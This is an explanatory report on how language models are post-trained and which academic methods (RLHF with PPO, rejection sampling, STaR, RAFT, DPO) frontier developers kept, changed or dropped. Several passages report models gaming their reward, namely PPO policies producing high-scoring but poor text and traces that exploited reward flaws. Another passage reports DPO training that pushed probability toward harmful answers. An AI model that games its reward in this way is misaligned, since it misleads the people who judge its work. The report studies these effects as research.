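# Which academic post-training methods frontier AI developers adopted, and how they fared at scale

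## How language models are post-trained and what counts as adopting a method

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Developers use it to make a model useful, capable and safe. The main methods are fine-tuning on example answers, learning from preferences between answers, reinforcement learning (RL), and distillation, which trains one model to match another. Researchers first tried many of these methods on small models, with tasks such as summarizing text or solving school mathematics. Some methods then appeared, often in altered form, in reports from developers of the largest models, and some of those disappeared from later reports.

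In this report, an academic method is one first published as a research experiment, even if the research team worked for a company. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, whether or not anyone can download its weights.

### What a pretrained model lacks

Pretraining teaches a network to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents, but a plausible continuation of a question may not be an answer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training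 the same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) traced such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, their base model, GPT-3, responded with three more story assignments. When asked what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and noted that GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time. The base model therefore had at least some of the ability but didn't use it reliably.

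### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI's remedy, published in March 2022, was InstructGPT: GPT-3 with three further steps of training.

The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. About 40 contractors wrote the answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves.

In the second step the contractors compared answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score r. The formula that links scores to human choices is:

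P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of answers A and B to calculate the probability that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people actually made, by minimizing −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the preference pairs. Because only differences matter, the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

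Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairs, because nine ranked answers yield 36 of them. But the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together in a batch. The reward model predicted about 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings it was trained on, and about 70% of those made by other contractors. The rankings themselves were noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

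The third step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The model, now called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to earn higher scores. The quantity to maximize was, in its basic form:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The training objective is the expected reward for answers y to prompts x, minus β times the policy's KL divergence from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved away from it. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, so an answer ten times as probable under the policy has a penalty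 of about 2.3β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which limits how much it can change to increase reward.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A policy optimized hard enough against it can produce text that scores well but reads badly. For example, in *Efficient RLHF*, a Microsoft study by Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), PPO models often learned to repeat their answers to questions from the StackExchange forums, even with a reference model to constrain them.

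OpenAI found that PPO had a different side effect: it made the model worse on several public benchmarks for reading comprehension and translation. Raising β did not fully reverse the decline. Mixing in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text reversed most of it, and the name InstructGPT usually refers to the model trained with this mix.

Many developers copied the procedure because of its results. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favored InstructGPT at about the same rate.

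### Why PPO is expensive

PPO is a general-purpose algorithm that predates its use on chatbots. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes its central feature, a limit on the size of each update. The algorithm divides the probability of an action (here, a token) under the new policy by its probability under the policy that generated it. Once this ratio leaves a set band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the reward favors, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

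PPO also has to assign credit to individual tokens, although the reward model scores an answer only once, at the end. A second trained network, called the value network or critic, estimates at every token how much reward to expect from there. This network accounts for much of the computing resources PPO requires. PPO then reinforces tokens that led to more reward than estimated and discourages those that led to less.

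*HetRL* (2025) lays out the order in which four networks run in one training step. The policy first generates answers. The reference model then computes the probabilities needed for the KL penalty, the reward model scores the answers, and the value network makes its estimates. Finally, the step updates the weights of the policy and the value network, while the other two networks stay frozen. In the simplest setup, all four are about the size of the language model, but OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, both to save compute and because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

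PPO therefore needs far more memory than SFT, more than three times as much by Santacroce and colleagues' estimate. They estimated that training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters using PPO would take 220 gigabytes, but each of their processors had only 80, and they never ran the full version because of the cost. PPO is also slow. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a typical PPO step took 582 seconds, including 160 to update the policy and 151, about a quarter of the total, to update the value network, which users never interact with.

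Ai2 compared PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs with a single loss and needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two servers, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO scored slightly lower on average, but the researchers had not tuned the reward model and say that more work might have improved PPO's results.

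Post-training takes little computation compared with pretraining, at least at the scale of 2022. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, 60 for the PPO stage and 4.9 for SFT. Much of the difficulty of PPO is in fitting several large networks into memory, keeping them synchronized and tuning the resulting system. This can be prohibitive for a university group, and even a large developer that can afford it has reason to prefer something simpler.

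### On-policy data, verifiable rewards and ablations

Post-training methods differ in where their training text comes from. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call training on-policy when it uses text the current model has just produced, and off-policy when the text comes from human writers, other models, or earlier versions of the same model. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy, and PPO is on-policy.

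Off-policy text can show a model behavior it would not yet produce by itself. But a model trained only to continue correct text written by others gets no practice in continuing its own text, including its mistakes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) discusses this mismatch under the name exposure bias. On-policy training uses text the model generates itself, so the model practices on the situations its own output leads to.

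In practice, developers use "on-policy" more loosely. In Tülu 3's "on-policy" preference pairs, one answer came from Ai2's own SFT model and the other from a different model. Ai2 generated the pairs before preference training and did not refresh them as the policy changed.

Rewards also come from different sources. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as whether an answer matches or a test passes, so no learned model has to judge the text. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model's score with a rule that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They applied it to about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems with known solutions and half instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A fixed check gives a policy less to exploit than a learned reward model does, but most of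 what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

Researchers test whether a component helps by running an ablation, in which they remove or replace only that component, train again and compare the results. When Ai2 replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the model that labels its preference pairs, the average benchmark score fell from 57.3 to 56.6. Whether a gap of that size is meaningful depends on how much scores vary by chance. In Tülu 3, five SFT runs of the 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed scored between 59.8 and 60.1. Three such runs at 70 billion parameters scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Three runs are few, but the spread among them is larger than many of the gains that post-training papers report. Ai2 ran most of its preference-data ablations on the smaller model, where experiments take less compute, and carried many of the choices over to the larger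 one.

### How the public recipe changed

The sequence of stages that developers describe has changed a good deal since InstructGPT. The table follows *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) by Lambert and Timbers, two researchers who had worked on Ai2's models. Rejection sampling, which appears in two rows, means generating many answers and keeping the best.

| Year | Model | Stages |
|---|---|---|
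| 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | SFT → reward model → PPO |
| 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Six rounds of: reward model → rejection sampling → SFT → DPO |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 (Ai2) | SFT → DPO → RL with verifiable rewards |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | SFT → RL for reasoning → SFT on rejection-sampled answers → final RL |
| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi), DeepSeek V4 | Specialist models, each trained with SFT and RL → distillation into one model |

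Not every developer follows the trend in the last row. Microsoft merged the specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) through SFT on their written solutions, and Moonshot's account of Kimi K2.5 does not mention merging specialists by distillation.

Developers now use very little of the 2022 recipe in its original form. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast, Lambert observes that they use few human-written demonstrations and that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Even SFT, the one stage in every row, now serves a different purpose. In 2022 it taught models basic instruction following, while its first use in DeepSeek-R1 is to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

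Such changes depend on how a developer is organized as well as on technical merit. Lambert thinks Ai2's three-stage recipe was simple partly because Ai2 could not expand its organization the way a large company can. Training separate specialist models suits a large organization because many teams can work in parallel.

### Four fates of a method

"Adopted" is too broad to describe what happens to a method between its first paper and a frontier model, so this report distinguishes four outcomes.

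A developer may keep the method as published, with the same loss function in the same role. InstructGPT comes close to this. Ouyang and colleagues followed a procedure from earlier experiments on summarizing text and continuing it in a given style, and applied it to the whole range of their customers' requests. But they changed how the reward model handled comparison pairs and added the pretraining term, so keeping a method is a matter of degree.

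A developer may instead modify the method, as Ai2 did when it used DPO for Tülu 3. Ai2 divided each answer's log-probability by the answer's length because standard DPO had not improved on the starting model in Ai2's tests.

A developer may also use a method for a different purpose. Meta trained a reward model for Llama 3, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, but used it only to filter sampled answers, not for reinforcement learning.

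Finally, developers may drop a method. DPO largely disappeared from the leading recipes after DeepSeek-R1, according to Timbers, although Ai2 still used it in Olmo 3 at the end of 2025.

A developer's decision to drop a method doesn't show that the method failed. Timbers suspects that some of these changes owe more to fashion than to careful ablations, and cites Nvidia, which reported large gains from an RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super after that kind of stage had gone out of style. A method's absence from a report also doesn't show that the developer dropped it, because the developer may just not have thought it worth describing.

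Developers differ in how much they disclose about these outcomes. Ai2 is among the most open. With Tülu 3, it released the weights, training data, code and an account of what had not worked. Developers such as DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Nvidia disclose somewhat less, but they publish weights and describe their training stages, sometimes in great detail. Nvidia has also released many of its datasets. Lambert finds the Chinese laboratories the most willing to share fine technical points. Developers of closed models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now disclose far less about how they post-train their strongest systems.

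Developers disclose training data least often. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found no released post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The public record of adoption therefore mostly covers models with downloadable weights, and it can omit a method that a closed developer uses every day.

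## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on the best of its own answers. It needs only a way to score answers and the supervised fine-tuning that developers already run, which made it an early alternative to PPO. Meta used it for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Since 2025, developers of reasoning models have used it mainly to prepare training data after reinforcement learning has produced most of the improvement.

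### How the loop works

In each round, the current model generates K answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ. A reward model or an automatic check scores them. The developer keeps the best answer to each prompt, or sometimes every correct one, and trains the model on the kept answers with SFT. The retrained model generates the answers for the next round.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so K = 10 attempts yield at least one right answer for about 89% of such problems. The training set contains only right answers, even though 80% of the model's attempts are wrong. If the model solves harder problems only 1% of the time, ten attempts yield a right answer for fewer than 10% of them, so the training set tilts toward problems the model can already solve.

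Selection also limits how far one round can move the model. An answer can win only if at least one of the K attempts produces it, so picking winners makes no answer more than K times as probable as before. The KL divergence of the winning answers from the model's ordinary answers is at most:

log K − (K − 1)/K

The formula follows from ranking the answers by score. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. The other K − 1 attempts all score below that answer with probability u^(K−1), and any of the K attempts could produce it, so selection multiplies its probability by K · u^(K−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers is log K + (K − 1) · E[log u]. For these answers E[log u] equals −1/K, so the average is log K − (K − 1)/K. Tied scores lower the result, so the formula gives a maximum.

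In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the limit is 1.40 for K = 10 and 2.43 for K = 30, so tripling K raises it by about one nat. Repeating the loop can move the model further, because each round starts from a better model.

### STaR and RAFT

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the loop to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no written reasoning. So they put a few worked examples in the prompt, had the model attempt every question once, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned GPT-J on that reasoning and repeated the process, starting from the original weights each time to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone, 60.0% after fine-tuning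 on answers without reasoning, and 68.8% after the loop.

The loop eventually stalls, because a question the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training set. For such questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and deleted the hint before training. This raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. After 36 rounds without hints, the training set covered only a quarter of the problems.

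A right answer can also come from bad reasoning, and random guessing among CommonsenseQA's five options is right 20% of the time. When the team sampled with more randomness to collect more right answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The starting model also matters, since the loop failed to start with the older and smaller GPT-2, even on arithmetic.

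STaR needs an answer key, which most requests to a chatbot don't have. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model instead. It started from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant. In each round, the model generated up to 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was fine-tuned on the best answer to each. The average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29, while PPO reached 2.08. Human raters who compared 100 pairs of answers preferred RAFT's in 66 cases and PPO's in 14. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, they preferred RAFT's in 44 cases and PPO's in 32.

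The comparison was not quite even because full PPO training, with its four networks, did not fit on the team's eight processors. The team therefore used PPO to train only a small set of added weights, while RAFT, which loads one network at a time, could update the whole model. RAFT's higher reward also depended on heavy sampling. With K = 8 it scored 2.14, about level with the PPO model that had the weaker penalty. The experiment is good evidence that a small laboratory can get more out of RAFT than PPO, but much weaker evidence that a developer with enough hardware for both would.

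Dong and colleagues found diminishing returns from larger K. At a slightly lower sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness), the reward was 2.18 for K = 8, 2.25 for K = 16 and 2.33 for K = 32. They also showed that the gap between the best of K answers and an average one grows at most in proportion to the square root of log K, and so argued for many rounds of sampling with a moderate K. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) supports this approach, reporting that training was far more sample-efficient with fresh samples from the updated model than with samples from the starting model.

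Because RAFT separates generating answers from training on them, one model can also train on another model's answers. The reward of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when it trained on its own selected answers, and to 0.74 when it trained on LLaMA's.

Other groups published closely related work in 2023, including Yuan and colleagues' study of mathematical reasoning and Gulcehre and colleagues' ReST. *BRiTE* (2025) connects this family of methods to expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between filling in hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. Here, the hidden quantity is the reasoning between a question and its answer.

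### Llama 2: one skill lost and recovered

Meta applied the loop to a much larger model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five versions of the chat model, V1 to V5. As new batches of human preference data arrived, Meta trained better reward models and started another round. It used only rejection sampling up to V4. After that, it ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again.

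Meta compared rejection sampling and PPO on breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt, all from the model as it stood at the start of the round. PPO draws one answer per prompt, from the model as updated by the previous step. Repeated rounds of rejection sampling reduce this difference.

Only the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for selection. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected answers, much as Dong and colleagues had trained GPT-Neo on LLaMA's output. This avoids sampling from every model but makes the smaller models' training off-policy. Meta left the effects of this distillation for later study.

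Meta trained V3 only on V2's answers. V3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then began to include top-scoring answers from all earlier rounds, and reported that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance. It had noticed the decline by reading outputs and gave no figures, so the sizes of the decline and the improvement are unknown. It is plausible that training only on V2's answers caused the decline, because if a skill slips in one round and the next training set contains only that round's answers, the model has few good examples from which to relearn it.

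Meta also had to keep adjusting the sampling temperature because the best setting changed as training went on. For the chat model after RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was between 1.2 and 1.3.

Starting around V3, before Meta added PPO, its reward models scored Llama 2's answers above ChatGPT's more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. Those scores are weak evidence, because Meta had also used reward models to choose the training answers. When GPT-4 was the judge, the lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. That version was trained with both rejection sampling and PPO, so its score can't be attributed to either method alone.

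### Llama 3: better filters and their side effects

For Llama 3, Meta dropped PPO and ended each of its six rounds with DPO. Rejection sampling now supplied a large part of the SFT data. For each prompt collected from human annotators, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 answers, usually from the previous round's best model or the model that was best at a particular skill, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. Sampling at this scale takes a lot of compute, and Meta more than doubled its speed, partly by letting all the answers to a prompt share the memory that holds the prompt.

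Meta also used the reward model to help clean the wider pool of training data. It counted an example as high quality if the example's reward was in the top quarter or if an earlier version of Llama 3 gave it the maximum rating. The two scores often disagreed, and using both identified more of the good examples in Meta's internal test than using either alone.

Meta's work with programming data suggests that a model learns little from its own answers unless something else separates the good ones from the bad. Its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved when they trained on code written by a larger model. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from, and training on its own code did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta therefore ran the code through automatic error checks and tests, returned failed solutions to the model with the error messages, and kept only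 the dialogues that eventually passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them.

When Meta could not simply run a code answer to check it, it used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade the answer's correctness and style. At first it kept only answers with perfect marks. This lowered benchmark scores, mainly because the filter removed too many hard prompts, creating the same bias toward easy problems as in the 1% example above. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

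### Whether learning only from successes is a handicap

One objection to rejection sampling is that it discards wrong answers, which reinforcement learning can use by making them less probable. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by comparing RAFT with PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, scores each answer against others to the same prompt.

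Xiong and colleagues trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampling four answers per prompt and automatically checking each final result. They also built RAFT++, which uses PPO's probability ratio and its limit on updates to correct for changes in the model since it generated the answers. The table gives their reported average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics benchmarks.

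| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On the larger model, plain RAFT nearly matched PPO, and RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO, a gap that could easily be chance. On the smaller model, GRPO led RAFT++ by 0.8 points.

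RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed sharply at around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model trained only on its successes soon produces samples that are all alike, which leaves little to select from. Relaxing the upper limit on updates kept entropy higher in the Llama model and improved RAFT++ late in training, which supports this explanation.

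Not all wrong answers are useful, however. Xiong and colleagues greatly improved a basic form of reinforcement learning by discarding prompts for which every answer was wrong. GRPO ignores these prompts automatically because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which leaves zero when all the answers are equally wrong. With GRPO, as with STaR without hints, the model therefore learns nothing from problems it never solves. GRPO's advantage over rejection sampling comes from wrong answers to problems the model sometimes gets right.

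The experiment covered only mathematics, small models and answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Frontier runs last much longer: Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning over many thousands of steps, with outputs that eventually reached 128,000 tokens. If the slowdown around iteration 100 carries over to such runs, a small early handicap would grow large, and developers would have good reason to leave the main optimization to reinforcement learning.

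### Collecting what reinforcement learning has found

In 2022 and 2023, rejection sampling was a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning (RL) or a step before it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* still teaches it as a step before RL, used to curate better training data. For DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), DeepSeek instead applied it after the RL for reasoning and used the model's own filtered answers as data for the second SFT stage. Lambert says in the Interconnects podcast that DeepSeek had already done something similar earlier in the process, using filtered samples from R1-Zero, a model trained by RL alone, to prepare the next model.

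*LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes how such a stage works. Once RL has stabilized, developers sample many answers and filter them for correctness, clarity and other qualities. They then mix the new reasoning examples, potentially hundreds of thousands, with existing SFT data. The combined set often has about 800,000 examples. Training on this mixture is meant to broaden the model's general abilities while preserving the reasoning ability it gained from RL.

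The same step can merge several models. According to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek trained six specialists with RL for DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), combined them through SFT on their outputs, and finished with one RL run on mixed tasks. Four months later, for V4, it replaced this SFT merge with on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own outputs.

Microsoft kept the older approach for MAI-Thinking-1, a model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active per token. It trained three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software work and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then sampled traces (full written solutions with their reasoning) from the specialists and fine-tuned a single model on them before a short final RL stage. Science, mathematics and competitive programming supplied 56% of the examples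 but 89% of the tokens, because their traces are long. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples and 2% of the tokens, and Microsoft found that the imbalance did not harm the model in those two areas.

Microsoft also used traces to recover from failed training runs. Early in the project, small numerical errors sometimes made a run collapse, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint often failed because its weights were already damaged. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on traces from the run preserved most of the gains from RL without the damage. The same procedure transferred gains to newer base models and let Microsoft filter out solutions that had exploited flaws in the reward.

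Fine-tuning on about a million traces was enough to match the model that generated them. Larger sets added little and risked narrowing the model's outputs, which would leave less to explore when RL resumed. Traces from very early in a run hurt performance, and using only traces from the final version gave weaker results once RL resumed. Microsoft suggests that traces from a range of strong versions provide more variety. Meta had reached a similar conclusion with Llama 2 and stopped relying only on answers from the latest round.

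In Microsoft's ablations, a training set that included traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as one made up only of successful traces. Microsoft still used only successful traces in the end because it had more than enough of them. In STaR, by contrast, bad reasoning that got through the filter did visible damage. The difference is probably that GPT-J, the model STaR trained, started with little reasoning ability, so the improvement had to come from the filter. Microsoft sampled its traces after RL had already made the improvement, so fine-tuning only had to pass it on.

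## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in May 2023, trains a model on both answers in a preference pair. Rejection sampling discards the losing answers. PPO uses them, but it needs a reward model, a value network and a constant supply of fresh samples. DPO needs none of these, and its loss takes only a few lines of code. From late 2023 to early 2025, many of the best-known models with downloadable weights were trained partly with DPO. It has since become rare in the recipes that leading developers describe.

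### From the RLHF objective to one loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) started from the objective of InstructGPT's PPO stage, which is to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. It used the fact that this problem has an exact analytical solution.

For one prompt x, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) over the answers y that the policy π writes, where ref is the reference model. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize, the average of:

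log [ π(y|x) / (ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator's values for all possible answers don't add up to 1. Dividing each value by their sum, Z(x), fixes that and shifts the objective only by a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is:

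π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 2.7 when β is 0.1, but only by about 1.1 when β is 1.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. The second step is to solve it for the reward:

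r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The third step puts this expression into the formula that InstructGPT's reward model used to predict human choices. That formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = sigmoid(β · log(π*(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − β · log(π*(rejected) / ref(rejected)))

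The last step replaces the ideal policy π* with the model in training, π, and maximizes the probability that the formula assigns to the choices in the dataset. The loss for one pair is:

−log sigmoid(β · [log(π(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / ref(rejected))])

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. Suppose after some training the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2 and the rejected answer's is −3. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, so the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474.

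An update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The more wrong the model is, the stronger the update. Its weight is the sigmoid of minus the margin, which is 0.38 for this pair and would be 0.62 if the model ranked the rejected answer higher by the same margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate.

DPO needs no text generation during training. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them, which cuts peak memory by about half. The drawback is that β and the dataset fix the target in advance. PPO applies its KL penalty to fresh samples throughout the run, and some developers adjust the penalty during training.

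### How the chosen answer can lose probability

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose the chosen answer's log-ratio is −1 instead of +2, and the rejected answer's is −6. The gap is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474, but the chosen answer now has only 37% of its original probability. Lambert uses a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model to show that the chosen answers' probability can fall even as the gap widens. Two answers to one prompt often share much of their wording, so an update that makes one less likely can easily make the other less likely too.

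The lost probability moves to other answers, and the dataset doesn't determine which ones. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) constructs a minimal case with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, because it never produces the rejected answer. But the chosen answer's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, and the policy mostly produces an answer nobody rated. PPO could not reach this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never gives.

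This case is extreme, because real language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. But when Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer absent from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. They also proved that every policy PPO can reach through a learned reward model minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some policies that minimize the DPO loss. In theory the two methods have the same optimum, but with limited data DPO has additional solutions, some of them bad.

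The effect can make a model less safe. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer some refusals of harmful requests over others. Training shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### The Stanford experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labeled the preference pairs, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

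The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, which was PPO's best setting, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did 57% of the time. PPO's win rate fell much faster than DPO's as the temperature rose. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. When the same models summarized news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO's won 26%.

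For the third task, answering questions in a dialogue, the team fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on a public dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. They had no good PPO model to compare with, because the one they found, from a well-known source, did no better than the base Pythia model at any setting they tried. They instead compared DPO with picking the best of 128 sampled answers, and DPO did about as well or better with a small fraction of the compute per answer.

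The results were good evidence that DPO works and is easy to run, since the team had barely tuned β. They were weaker evidence of how DPO compares with PPO, because PPO is hard to tune and one of the two larger tasks had no working PPO baseline. The paper left tests on much larger models to future work.

### Why DPO took until autumn to catch on

DPO came out when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, yet they took about five months to get strong chat models out of it. They had been using too high a learning rate, the setting that determines the size of each update. The successful models used 5 × 10⁻⁷. According to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, the usual default is 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times higher, and the low value confused many practitioners. The groups probably also lacked suitable data until UltraFeedback was released that autumn. This public dataset contains 64,000 prompts,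 each with four answers written by various models and rated by GPT-4.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 synthetic conversations, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated of four answers as the chosen answer and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 processors. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and which Meta trained with rounds of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was still much worse than the leading closed models at mathematics and programming.

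An ablation separates the effect of the loss from that of the data. After SFT alone, the model scored 6.64. A further pass of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers lowered the score to 6.19, whereas one pass of DPO on the same dataset instead raised it to 7.00. So the gain came from contrasting good answers with worse ones, not simply from training on good ones. DPO without any SFT scored only 4.76, because the model never learned the format of a conversation.

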